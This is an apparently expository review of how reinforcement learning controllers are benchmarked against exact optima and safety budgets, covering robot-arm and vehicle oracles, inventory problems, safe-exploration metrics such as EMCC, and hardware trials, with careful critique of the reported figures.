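A program generates the problems from random parameters and puts each one through three checks:

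- B must be positive definite at every point of a grid of states, so that the best action is unique. If R is positive definite, this always holds in theory, and a failure points to a numerical or programming error.
- The two sides of the equation for V\* must agree at every grid point to within a small tolerance.
- The state must stay bounded when the oracle controls the system in simulation.

The third check matters because the optimum of a discounted cost can let the state grow, as the example x' = 2x + u showed. In systems where Q = βP, the oracle always shrinks deviations if β > 1 − γ, but the equations alone do not guarantee this for smaller β.

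The first family imitates a robot arm with n joints. Its state consists of n angles and n angular velocities, and its actions are n torques. Each torque is multiplied by the cosine of its joint's angle, so the torque has no effect when the joint is at 90°. The rotation S(s) contains terms that resemble gravity and the coupling between neighbouring joints. A parameter p between 0 and 1 scales the strength of all actions.

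The second family simulates a vehicle that the controller steers by commanding accelerations. Designers can delay a command's effect by inserting extra stages between the command and the velocity, or couple several vehicles together. They can also make the task unstable by setting how fast the state grows near the target without control, though the oracle can still stabilise it.

The systems resemble real machines only loosely. Ibrahim and colleagues also give ordinary equations of motion, in which a joint's new angle is its old angle plus the time step multiplied by its velocity. The drift formula generally gives a different new angle, and the proof of optimality covers only the drift formula. A large gap on the "arm" therefore shows that a controller is far from optimal on a difficult nonlinear system, but it is weak evidence about real robot arms.

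### Five standard algorithms against the oracle

Ibrahim and colleagues tested five widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO and A2C learn only from data the current controller has just produced, while SAC, TD3 and DDPG also reuse older data stored in a replay buffer. They used three regimes: the arm with varied starting states, the arm with one repeated starting state, and the vehicle. Episodes lasted 512 steps on the arm and 700 on the vehicle.

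The table gives the mean relative gap as a multiple of the oracle's cost, with 95% intervals in brackets. A value of 1 means the controller's cost was twice the oracle's.

| Algorithm | Arm, varied starts | Arm, fixed start | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 (49–845) | 65 (37–96) | 15.8 (4.6–30.7) |
| A2C | 2,360 (1,930–2,790) | 1,110 (458–2,150) | 5,600 (1,060–13,300) |
| SAC | 165 (46–347) | 1,510 (800–2,440) | 7,760 (1,150–15,600) |
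| TD3 | 59 (36–86) | 1,530 (761–2,690) | 12,200 (4,200–22,400) |
| DDPG | 2,290 (912–3,830) | 648 (251–1,340) | 14,600 (3,370–31,300) |

TD3 had the smallest gap on the arm with varied starts and the largest with a fixed start, where its gap was 26 times as big. PPO had the smallest gap on the arm with a fixed start and on the vehicle. PPO's lead is far outside the intervals in both cases, but TD3's interval with varied starts overlaps those of SAC and PPO. The intervals do not account for chance differences between training runs.

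Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that varied starts help TD3 and SAC by filling the replay buffer with diverse data, and that PPO's small updates suit a narrow range of states. This is plausible but untested in the experiment, and DDPG, which also uses a replay buffer, had a smaller gap with the fixed start. They also write in their summary that A2C and DDPG performed poorly throughout, but in their table DDPG came second with a fixed start and A2C came second on the vehicle.

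Training budgets were unequal on the vehicle. Ibrahim and colleagues say in their set-up that all algorithms had matched numbers of steps, but in their results they say that PPO and A2C had substantially more. The other three also spent their first steps collecting data without learning. Extra training probably explains part of PPO's lead, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because A2C also had a larger budget and still ended with a gap of 5,600.

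The gap may also come partly from limits on the learners' actions. All five algorithms had the same limits, but the proof that the oracle is optimal assumes it can choose any action. If the oracle ever needs an action beyond those limits, no learner could close the gap completely, because the true optimum under the limits would have a higher cost than the oracle. On an unstable system, the difference could be large.

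The experiments also varied p, the strength of the actions. Stronger actions make the task easier under optimal control, yet the learners fell further behind the oracle as p grew. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the oracle used the extra strength well while the learners improved more slowly, partly because a strong actuator magnifies each mistake.

In October 2026, Ouerdane and colleagues extended the construction to optimal costs with kinks. Kinks arise when the best controller switches abruptly between actions, as a thermostat does. The derivative in step 2 does not exist at the switching points, so their certificate replaces it with a generalised condition that allows kinks. They also consider tasks where the learner sees only part of the state.

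### What the regret figures measure

Ibrahim and colleagues report both the gap and a regret for each algorithm. Evaluated at the learner's own states, their regret formula is a discounted version of the one that Ouerdane and colleagues print, so it also leaves out each action's effect on later states.

In these systems the stage cost is a state cost plus an action cost. The formula compares the learner's action with the oracle's in the same state, so the state cost cancels and only the difference in action cost remains. The formula therefore does not penalize a controller for letting the state drift far from its target.

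Suppose the scalar system starts at x = 2, without noise or discounting, and the learner does nothing for ten steps. The state stays at 2, which costs 4 per step and 40 in total. The oracle brings the state back at a total cost of 6.5, so the true gap is 33.5. At x = 2, the oracle's action would cost 1.53, while the learner's costs 0. The formula therefore gives −1.53 per step and a total regret of −15.3, which would mean that the learner performs better than the optimum.

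The printed regrets may not follow the printed formula, however. In their discussion, Ibrahim and colleagues describe regret as the difference between the learner's reward and the oracle's. If that is what they calculated, dividing the regret by the relative gap should give roughly the oracle's cost, and so roughly the same number for every algorithm in a regime. It does so fairly well:

| Regime | Lowest regret | Highest regret | Regret divided by relative gap |
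|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, varied starts | 214 (TD3) | 9,280 (DDPG) | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Arm, fixed start | 4,080 (PPO) | 90,300 (SAC) | 47 to 63 |
| Vehicle | 3.0 (PPO) | 3,220 (DDPG) | 0.11 to 0.23 |

On this reading, the oracle's cost on the vehicle was only about 0.2, and dividing by such a small number makes every relative gap larger. PPO's excess cost, 15.8 times the optimum, would then be about 3 units.

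Regret and relative gap rank the algorithms differently in two regimes. With varied starts, DDPG has a slightly smaller gap than A2C but a larger regret. With a fixed start, SAC has a slightly smaller gap than TD3 but a larger regret. In both pairs the gaps differ by at most 3% and the intervals overlap widely, so neither ranking is reliable.

### Inventory problems with an exact solution

The lost-sales problem is a standard test in inventory research. In each period a shop orders units of a product, which arrive after a fixed number of periods called the lead time. Customers who find the shelf empty leave without buying. The shop pays 1 for each unit left in stock and a penalty for each lost sale. The state consists of the stock in hand and every order still on its way, so it grows with the lead time, and dynamic programming can find the exact optimum only when the lead time is short.

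In an early test of deep reinforcement learning, Gijsbrechts and colleagues applied A3C, a generic algorithm, to six of these problems and tried about 250 hyperparameter settings on each. The best run on each problem had a gap of between 3.0% and 6.7%. A simple rule, the capped base-stock policy, had a smaller gap on all six. It orders enough to bring stock, including goods on their way, up to a fixed level, but never more than a set amount at once.

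Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Controlled Learning for Inventory Control*, designed an algorithm for problems dominated by random demand. It begins with an ordinary base-stock policy and improves it in three rounds. In each round, the algorithm:

1. visits 5,000 states that are likely to occur in practice;
2. simulates each possible order in a state for 40 periods, over an average budget of 1,000 demand scenarios per order, and exposes competing orders to the same demands;
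3. repeatedly drops the worse half of the orders, so that most of the simulation goes to the promising ones;
4. trains a neural network to predict the best order from the state.

A small example in the paper shows why many scenarios are needed. In two of three scenarios, ordering nothing was cheaper than ordering one unit (5 versus 7, and 1 versus 3). In the third, ordering nothing cost 18 and ordering one unit cost 9, so ordering one unit was cheaper on average. An algorithm given only one scenario would probably have learned the wrong action.

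On small problems, Temizöz and colleagues calculate the long-run average cost of both the optimal and the learned controller by solving equations rather than by simulation, so their gaps have no sampling error. They report the best of the three networks for each problem, usually the last. Because the costs are exact, choosing the best network doesn't overstate its performance, though a typical network from the same procedure may be worse.

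Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) train the controller more directly in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*. The equations for stock are known, and demand does not depend on the orders, so a program can replay any demand history under any controller. It can also calculate how each weight in the controller's neural network affects the total cost, and adjust the weights to reduce that cost. This works if the cost changes smoothly with order size, so Alvo and colleagues treat orders as continuous during training and round them afterwards where necessary.

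The two studies share six lost-sales problems with the earlier work on A3C:

| Lead time | Penalty | A3C, best of about 250 settings | Capped base-stock | Alvo and colleagues, worst of 12 settings | Temizöz and colleagues, best of 3 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.2% | < 0.25% | < 0.25% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 9 | 4.8% | 0.43% | < 0.25% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0% | 0.67% | < 0.25% | 0.03% |
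| 3 | 9 | 3.1% | 1.34% | < 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 4 | 6.7% | 1.63% | < 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 9 | 3.4% | 1.04% | < 0.25% | 0.04% |

Alvo and colleagues cannot resolve gaps below 0.25% here because they took the optimal costs, rounded to two decimals, from an older paper. The lowest of those costs is 4.04, and 0.01 is 0.25% of 4.04.

They tested four settings in all, each with its own reference:

| Setting | Reference | Problems | Average gap | Largest gap |
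|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store, customers wait | exact formula | 24 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| One store, lost sales | dynamic programming | 16 | < 0.25% | < 0.25% |
| Four locations in a row, customers wait | best controller of a class known to contain the optimum | 16 | 0.35% | 0.69% |
| One warehouse and 3 to 10 stores, customers wait | lower bound on the optimal cost | 24 | ≤ 0.15% | ≤ 0.47% |

The figures in the last row are upper limits on the true gap. Those in the third row may be too low, because Alvo and colleagues found the reference by a numerical search that may have fallen short of the optimum.

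For the two settings with several locations, the reported gaps come from the best of three runs, because a run occasionally ended with a poor controller. These gaps therefore show what the method can achieve, but not how often it fails. The evidence on reliability is better for lost sales, where all 192 runs (16 problems with 12 hyperparameter settings each) came within 0.25% of the optimum.

Temizöz and colleagues also tested products that expire and orders with random lead times. Their algorithm's average gap was 0.03% for expiring products, compared with 4.1% for the best simple rule, and 0.1% for random lead times, compared with 7.1%. When they removed the shared demands and the halving procedure but kept the same simulation budget, the average gap rose from 0.02% to 1.2% for lost sales, and to 0.8% for the other two problems. Without these techniques, the algorithm would have needed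 more than 100 times as many scenarios to identify the best orders equally well.

### Results since 2025

In the journal version of their paper, Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2025) report a largest gap of 0.2%, up from 0.1% in the preprint. Both versions used one set of hyperparameters for all problems. Maggiar and colleagues measured a similar gap, 0.41%, the same year, although their network had to infer each product's demand from 32 observations.

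Other recent gaps are much larger. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a method that steers a learned controller towards the base-stock form, and measures the gap from the optimal controller for the true demand distribution. Steering reduced the gap in all six comparisons on test data, where the gaps ranged from 5.0% to 44.6% without it and from 3.4% to 26.4% with it.

One of the steered controllers was 1.26% better than the optimum on the validation data but 6.58% worse on the test data. The apparent improvement over the optimum must come from luck in a limited sample or from fitting to that sample. If the optimum had not been known, the validation score would not have looked suspicious.

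Generic algorithms still need a lot of tuning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in the *DeepStock* study, DDPG needed 17 hyperparameter configurations and PPO needed 32 to beat a controller trained through a differentiable simulator, the approach that Alvo and colleagues use. With the base-stock form built in, DDPG needed 11 and PPO needed 7. The survey also reports that Alibaba uses the method to restock its shopping platform Tmall.

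### Why the gaps differ so much

The choice of algorithm explains only part of the contrast between the two fields. A3C came within 7% of the optimum on lost sales. A2C, a close relative of A3C and one of the five algorithms tested on the arm and the vehicle, had a gap of at least 1,110 times the oracle's cost in every regime. Tailored algorithms later reduced the gap on lost sales by a few percentage points, which is far less than the difference between the two fields.

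Stability probably accounts for much more. In the cheapest lost-sales problem, the optimal cost is 4.04 per period. A shop that never orders loses an average of five sales per period at a penalty of 4 each, so it pays 20, a relative gap of about 395%. Even this controller has a smaller relative gap than PPO's 1,580% on the vehicle.

A shop can do worse by ordering too much. If it orders one unit more than it sells in every period, its stock and holding cost grow linearly. In an unstable system, errors grow exponentially. At 1% per step, a deviation is about 1,000 times as large after 700 steps, and its squared cost, before discounting, is about a million times as large. A few trials with this kind of growth can determine the mean gap.

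Inventory controllers can also perform worse when they run for longer than their training episodes. When Alvo and colleagues trained on episodes of 50 periods in the setting with a warehouse and several stores, average costs rose significantly in longer simulations. They solved the problem by training on episodes of 100 periods.

Both tailored inventory methods also use the equations for stock and can replay the same demands under different orders. The five algorithms of Ibrahim and colleagues had no access to the equations and had to learn from the states and rewards they encountered. For tuning, Gijsbrechts and colleagues searched through hundreds of settings per problem, while Ibrahim and colleagues describe no comparable search.

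Finally, the two fields summarise their results differently. Even an optimally run shop pays for leftover stock and lost sales in each period, so the denominator of its relative gap is never close to zero. The vehicle's oracle may incur almost no penalty, so the denominator there can be close to zero. The inventory studies often report the best of several runs or networks, which leaves out failures that a mean over all trials would include.

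The published experiments cannot separate these causes. Ibrahim and colleagues note that their problems also suit classical control methods, but they report results only for the five learning algorithms. If a tuned classical method that uses the equations came close to the oracle on the arm, the large gaps would be due mainly to the learning algorithms and their tuning. If it also fell far short, the systems themselves would be the more likely cause.

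### What a ranking leaves out

On the vehicle, PPO's cost was almost 17 times the oracle's. PPO would still look like a clear success in a ranking of the algorithms, because its gap was about 350 times smaller than the next-best algorithm's.

Knowing the optimum also shows when little improvement is possible. For lost sales with a lead time of 2 and a penalty of 4, the capped base-stock policy is within 0.25% of the optimum, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than that. The best simple rule for expiring products has an average gap of 4.1%, which makes a better algorithm worth the effort.

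Small gaps on small problems may not carry over to large ones. With a penalty of 39, a controller trained by Temizöz and colleagues had a gap of 0.10% at a lead time of 4. At a lead time of 10, where the optimum is unknown, a controller trained with the same settings had a cost of 14.22 per period, about the same as the plain base-stock policy. Training on 20,000 states instead of 5,000 lowered the cost to 13.48. The cost with 5,000 states was therefore at least 5% above the optimum, apart from a small simulation error, and the gap with 20,000 states is unknown.

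None of these experiments measured safety. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude constraints from their quadratic problems, so their oracle is the unconstrained optimum. The inventory optimum allows shortages whenever preventing them would cost more. If a missing unit costs 4 and a stored one costs 1, the optimal controller for a single store whose customers wait runs short in about one period in five. That would be unsafe for a hospital stocking an essential drug, even though the controller's optimality gap is zero.

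## Safety violations recorded during training

An optimality gap measured on a finished controller does not reflect what happened during training. Cumulative regret covers training but counts only control cost.

### When the learning period matters

The scalar learner that does nothing for its first 100 steps and then switches to the optimal controller has a final gap of zero. But with Gaussian noise and the earlier safety limit of 3, it exceeds the limit on about 60 of those 100 steps. The optimal controller would take almost 11,000 steps to exceed the limit as many times.

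Cumulative regret would show a problem in this case, because the idle steps also raise the control cost, but it doesn't always reflect safety violations. In the scalar system, the controllers with k = 1/3 and k = 1 have exactly the same average cost, 2.0 per step, so a learner that uses either one for 1,000 steps accumulates a regret of about 382. About 25 of those steps are unsafe with k = 1/3, compared with fewer than 3 with k = 1.

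Safety violations during training matter when a robot learns on its own hardware or a controller keeps learning in service, because each unsafe step can damage something or hurt someone. In a simulator, a crash requires only a reset and a little computing time.

Training in a simulator postpones the risk until deployment, when errors in the simulator's physics first have consequences. The simulator may leave out friction, delays or the behaviour of people nearby. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (*Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023) warn that results from their simulated tasks may not carry over to complex real applications, and that these tasks omit safety concerns specific to working alongside humans.

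Most experiments on safe learning run in simulators. This lets researchers count violations without harming anyone, but the counts apply only to the simulated hazards.

### Measures of safety during training

The simplest measure is the cost rate, the total safety cost of training divided by the number of training steps. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in 2019 with Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The idle learner above has about 66 unsafe steps in its first 1,000, so its cost rate is about 0.066.

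Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, call the same quantity "cost regret". The formula doesn't subtract an oracle's cost, so it measures regret only against an oracle that is never unsafe. In the scalar system, even the optimal controller has a rate of 0.0056, and the idle learner's rate exceeds it by about 0.061. Zhan and colleagues also divide each algorithm's rate by that of PPO, which has no safety limit, so a value of 0.2 means one fifth of PPO's safety cost per step.

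The rate of unsafe steps doesn't reflect how long training lasted. A learner with a rate of 0.05 over one million steps takes 50,000 unsafe steps, while one with a rate of 0.02 over ten million takes 200,000. Training lengths do differ this much in practice. On most of their tasks, Zhan and colleagues trained their own algorithm for one million steps and some of its competitors for ten million.

The share of episodes over the limit measures how often a learner exceeds its safety budget. If 40 of 1,000 training episodes exceed the budget, the share is 4%. The size of the excess doesn't affect the share, so with a budget of 25, an episode with a safety cost of 26 counts the same as one with a safety cost of 500.

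The highest safety cost in any single episode shows how severe the worst failure was, which an average can hide. Four episodes with safety costs of 0, 3, 2 and 90 average 23.75, which is within a budget of 25, though the last episode far exceeds it. This maximum never falls as training continues, so it is comparable only between runs of similar length.

None of these measures records whether unsafe steps come one at a time or in a long stretch. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed the expected maximum of consecutive cost steps (EMCC) for this purpose. To compute it:

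1. Find the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes that the learner collects between updates.
3. Average over the batches.

If the longest runs in a batch of three 50-step episodes are 2, 8 and 3 steps, the batch has a value of 8/50 = 0.16. If the next batch has a value of 0.04, the EMCC over both is 0.10. Eckel and colleagues calculate the EMCC separately for each third of training, and can average only the worst batches, such as the worst 10%.

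### Two histories with the same total

Suppose two learners each train for 100 episodes of 100 steps, with a budget of 4 unsafe steps per episode. The first takes one unsafe step in every episode, while the second takes none in 99 episodes and 100 in the remaining one.

| Measure | Scattered violations | One long violation |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety cost | 100 | 100 |
| Cost rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
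| Episodes over the budget | 0% | 1% |
| Worst episode | 1 | 100 |
| EMCC, batches of 10 episodes | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| EMCC, batches of 1 episode | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EMCC of the worst 10% of batches, batches of 10 episodes | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| EMCC of the worst 10% of batches, batches of 1 episode | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The total and the cost rate are the same for both histories. The histories differ most clearly in their worst episode and only slightly in the share of episodes over the budget. With a budget of zero, the other learner would look better on that share, because every episode in the scattered history would exceed the budget.

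The EMCC also distinguishes the two histories, but its value depends on the batch size. With batches of a single episode, the plain average is the same for both. On Eckel and colleagues' own test tasks, two of the five algorithms collected ten episodes per batch and the other three collected one, so identical behaviour could give the first two a higher EMCC.

The EMCC also misses violations that stop and start. If a learner has two bad episodes in which every second step is unsafe, its total is again 100 and its worst episode has a cost of 50. Its longest run of unsafe steps is one, so with batches of ten its EMCC is at most 0.002, lower than for the scattered history.

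When two training histories have the same number of unsafe steps, which one is worse depends on the kind of harm. A motor may survive a hundred brief overloads but burn out in one long one. If each unsafe step breaks a different vase, the two histories are equally bad.

### The earlier record on Safety Gym

Most standard algorithms for learning under a safety budget are either Lagrangian or trust-region methods. Lagrangian methods put a rising weight on the safety cost, like the multiplier used to compute constrained oracles. Trust-region methods, such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO), make only small changes to the controller at each update, chosen to keep the estimated safety cost within the budget. Both apply the budget to the average cost per episode. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) note in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that such algorithms may perform well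 once they have converged, but usually have poor safety during learning.

Early violations follow from the design of Lagrangian methods, which raise the weight on violations only after violations have occurred. In the experiments of Eckel and colleagues, one such algorithm started with a weight of 0.001 and another with a weight of zero, so at first they penalized violations little or not at all. CPO predicts the effect of each update from local approximations, which, as Ji and colleagues point out, sometimes lead to unsuitable updates.

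Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms with three training seeds each. Three of their tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and the others come from Circle2D, where a point must get as close as possible to the centre of a circular forbidden zone without entering it. The table gives some of their results, with EMCC values averaged over the worst 10% of batches. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag are Lagrangian methods, SAC-LB uses a barrier that penalises the learner as it nears the budget, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes.

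| Task (budget per episode) | Algorithm | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Safety cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle (25) | CPO | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 13.2 |
| PointCircle (25) | SAC-Lag | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182.4 |
| PointGoal (25) | TRPO-Lag | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 27.1 |
| PointGoal (25) | SAC-Lag | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 57.1 |
| Hopper (25) | TRPO-Lag | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 15.1 |
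| Hopper (25) | SAC-LB | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 369.3 |
| Circle2D, level 3 (5) | CPO | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.3 |
| Circle2D, level 3 (5) | WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Circle2D, level 3 (5) | TRPO-Lag | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.0 |

With CPO and TRPO-Lag, the longest violations mostly came early, and violations became shorter as training went on, except with TRPO-Lag on PointGoal. The other three algorithms, which reuse old data, showed no clear trend. SAC-LB's violations grew longer on Hopper, a hopping robot with a speed limit.

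CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate on level 3 of Circle2D, but WCSAC had much longer runs of unsafe steps late in training. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. CPO had shorter runs despite its larger batches, which strengthens this conclusion. After training, however, CPO exceeded the budget, while WCSAC had almost no safety cost. On safety grounds, an engineer who trains in a simulator would prefer WCSAC for its final controller, while one who trains on hardware might prefer CPO for its behavior during training.

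TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC in the last third, even though it exceeded the budget. It had learned a short route across the forbidden zone that took about 9 of the 50 steps in an episode, or 0.18 of the episode. It therefore scored better with a short violation in every episode than other algorithms did with occasional long ones. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the EMCC together with the curve of safety cost per episode, which shows this behaviour.

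In a larger comparison by Ji and colleagues, PPO, which does not limit safety cost, ended training with an average safety cost 1.3 to 33 times the budget on 20 navigation tasks. PPO-Lag, its Lagrangian version, ended over the budget on 6 of the 20 tasks and CPO on 12. During training, though, PPO-Lag's cost swung more widely around the budget than CPO's and was more often far above it. A version of PPO-Lag that adjusts the weight on safety cost according to the size, history and trend of the excess, as a PID controller would, spent less time far above the budget.

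The number of violations recorded for an algorithm also depends on its implementation. On a task in which a car presses buttons, CPO ended at 1.75 times the budget in Ji and colleagues' implementation, and at 3.65 and 3.30 times the budget in two others.

A learner can reduce violations by practising in a model of its surroundings. Zhan and colleagues did this for robots that see only camera images. Their algorithm had a lower cost rate than two other model-based methods on every Safety Gym task they tested except PointGoal2. They did not expect a cost rate of zero, because a robot with a single forward-facing camera in unknown surroundings cannot see every hazard.

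### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues published experiments on SOOPER, their algorithm that switches to a safe controller when its safety budget is at risk. They began with five simulated tasks, including navigation and a race car.

For each task, the researchers trained the safe controller under altered physics, then let SOOPER continue in the original simulator, which stood in for the real world. In some tasks, they changed the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. For the race car, they started with a simple model that ignores the forces between tyres and ground, then switched to one that includes them.

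The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also falls back on a backup controller, and with two constrained learning methods, CRPO and a primal-dual (Lagrangian) method. All algorithms started from the same safe controller and ran with five seeds. SOOPER's highest recorded safety cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks. Its reward matched or exceeded that of every competitor that stayed within the budget.

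Each recorded safety cost was an average estimated from 128 episodes, so a single episode could have had a much higher cost than the highest recorded value. If 127 episodes had no safety cost and one had a cost of 1,280, the recorded value would be 10. However, Wendl and colleagues added up the safety costs without discounting, so late violations counted in full, whereas their theorem discounts them.

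SOOPER also stayed within the budget when it controlled a swinging pole from 64 × 64 pixel images, and when it started with a controller trained only on two million recorded steps of a navigation task. It did not exceed the budget under random disturbances of up to 0.25 to its actions, which range from −1 to 1, although its safe controllers had trained without disturbances. Wendl and colleagues attribute this to the caution of those controllers.

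They then changed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed:

- **Ending simulated episodes at the hand-over.** Without this, the learner received no signal that it had triggered the safe controller, and safety costs stayed high. With it, the learner triggered the safe controller less and less often.
- **Pessimism.** On the pole task, giving more weight to uncertainty in the safety estimate made the learner respect the budget more reliably. Less weight allowed higher rewards.
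- **Optimism.** The bonus for visiting uncertain states gave the lowest average regret at an intermediate size. With a small bonus the learner explored too little, and with a large one it gave up reward to explore. The choice mattered less as the number of episodes grew. Using a stand-in for the optimum would not change this ranking, because it would shift every average regret equally.
- **The safe controller's knowledge of the task.** When the goal shrank to half its size, a backup that simply braked kept the robot safe but slowed learning. Learners that began from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

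The hardware trial used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in steering and position measurements made the task harder than in simulation. The safety cost included the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, so a collision at twice the speed counted four times as much. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting controller, and the reported safety cost stayed within the budget throughout. Wendl and colleagues repeated the trial with a starting controller trained on 25,000 steps recorded on the real car, and SOOPER again improved while staying within the budget.

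This is better evidence about learning on hardware than any simulation, though it comes from one small car among fixed obstacles. It does not give the optimality gap. SOOPER roughly doubled the starting controller's reward, which would be about 90% of the best possible reward if that controller earned 45%, but only 40% if it earned 20%.

### A racing car and a drone without resets

Prajapat and colleagues tested their algorithm SageDynX on learners that never return to a starting position. In simulation, a car had to follow the middle of an elliptical track without touching its edges. A two-propeller drone had to trace a heart shape in wind while keeping its position, tilt and speeds within limits. Each experiment used ten seeds.

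Prajapat and colleagues used a controller that knew the system's equations exactly to represent the optimum. They call it clairvoyant, but they describe its advantage as knowing the dynamics, not future disturbances, so it is closer to a causal optimum. They measured regret as the distance between the learner's position and this controller's position at the same moment.

Distance from the reference is an easy way to measure regret, but it isn't a control cost. A car one metre behind the reference on the same line has the same regret as a car one metre closer to the edge of the track, although only the second car is in more danger. A car could also take a different path that earns as much reward as the reference path and still have regret.

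SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two simpler approaches. One never updated its model, and its drone soon drifted off the heart-shaped path. The other explored for a fixed period, 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car, before following the path. SageDynX also left the path at first to gather data, but returned to it sooner. Prajapat and colleagues label the plotted regret as cumulative but describe it as declining. A running sum of distances can't decline, so the curves probably show an average per step.

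Prajapat and colleagues observed no violations by the car or the drone. Their theorem guarantees this only if every plan is safe under all plausible models, but in the experiments they used 15 sampled models in place of the full set. The theory requires an extra safety margin to compensate for the limited number of samples. They left it out and adjusted the number of samples until the safety limits held. The lack of violations is therefore better evidence for the tuned program than for the theorem. On a real machine, the tuning might have caused violations.

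### Limits of the evidence

The most obvious weakness is the small number of seeds. By the earlier formula, five training runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and ten with up to 26%. The proofs may justify more confidence, but only where their assumptions hold.

Rare and severe events also have little influence on most safety costs. In Safety Gym's navigation tasks, each step inside a hazard zone usually adds 1 to the cost, however much damage it would do. SOOPER's race-car task improves on this by using kinetic energy in its cost, but a suitable scale is harder to find when harms range from a scratch to an injury.

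Episodes that end early can make a learner look safe. A robot that is unsafe in 9 of its first 10 steps and then falls over, ending the episode, has a safety cost of 9, well within a budget of 25. A robot that walks for 1,000 steps and is unsafe in 50 of them exceeds the budget, although it was unsafe only 5% of the time. Eckel and colleagues found this effect on Hopper early in training, where TRPO-Lag had lower safety costs per episode than SAC-LB but much shorter episodes. The cost rate and the EMCC remove this advantage by dividing by the number of steps.

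Some algorithms end episodes on purpose. In the method of Wachi and colleagues, the learner makes an emergency stop and returns to the start when it can no longer identify a safe action with enough confidence. They report no violations during training on a grid world and on Safety Gym. A learner with no violations but 500 emergency stops may be impractical if a person has to reset the machine each time, so the number of stops should appear next to the number of violations. Some systems can't make such a stop, such as a drone whose motors have failed in mid-air.

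The experimenter also decides what counts as safe. In Circle2D, a budget of 5 lets the point spend 10% of every episode in the forbidden zone, so an algorithm reported to have "satisfied the constraint" may have taken thousands of unsafe steps. Violation counts also normally cover only the final runs. If an experimenter tries 20 settings and reports one, the count leaves out the violations under the other 19, even though they would have been real on hardware.

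### One score or two

A single score is convenient because an automatic search for good settings needs one number to optimise, and with two numbers it is often unclear which algorithm is better. Reporting two numbers also lets authors emphasise the more flattering one.

But a combined score can hide what readers most need to know. In one comparison, Ji and colleagues divided the average reward over ten tasks by the average safety cost, both on normalised scales:

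| Algorithm | Average reward | Average safety cost (budget = 1) | Reward divided by cost | Tasks over the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 4 of 10 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 3 of 10 |

CPO exceeded the budget on all four navigation tasks, by 10% to 75%, but its average of 0.90 is within the budget because its costs were low on the six speed-limit tasks. A robot that barely moves can also score well on the ratio of reward to safety cost. With a reward of 0.05 and a safety cost of 0.01, it would score 5, about eight times as much as PPO-Lag.

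Ji and colleagues also mark the algorithm with the highest reward among those within the budget, as do Eckel and colleagues. Under this rule, a high reward cannot make up for exceeding the budget, and an algorithm gets no credit for being safer than the budget requires. But chance can decide the winner when an algorithm's safety cost is close to the budget. On one speed-limit task, TRPO-Lag had a safety cost of 1.01 times the budget, and with only a few seeds the figure could easily have been 0.99.

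A penalty per unsafe step is more transparent if authors also publish the gap and the violations separately, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

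## Comparisons in engineering applications

Engineers who test a learned controller on a building, a battery or a computer network rarely know the best achievable cost, and they cannot test a second controller under exactly the same winter conditions. They therefore compare the learned controller with an optimiser that has perfect foresight of recorded data, a conventional controller, or the best alternative found by search. These comparisons include real disturbances and controllers used in practice, but most lack a certified optimum, repeated training runs and a record of constraint violations during training.

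### Perfect foresight on recorded data

*Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (Hussain, Samar and colleagues, 2026) replayed the year 2023 at a commercial site in Portugal with solar panels and a simulated 200 kWh battery. Electricity cost €0.09 per kWh at night and €0.20 at peak times, and the site earned €0.055 per kWh exported.

The reference was an optimiser that knew each day's demand and solar output in advance. The conventional controller used model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the system. It planned once a day, assuming that demand and sunshine would match the previous day's. The learned controller used soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

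| Controller | Yearly saving from the battery | Share of the foresight saving | Relative gap to foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | €7,734 | 100% | 0% |
| MPC with the previous day's data | €7,675 | 99.2% | 0.25% |
| No battery | €0 | 0% | 33% |
| SAC | −€1,284 | −17% | 38% |

The relative gaps follow from the reported foresight saving of 24.6% of the bill, which implies a bill of about €31,400 without the battery. But the site used 143.8 MWh, which would cost at most €28,760 at the peak price, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.

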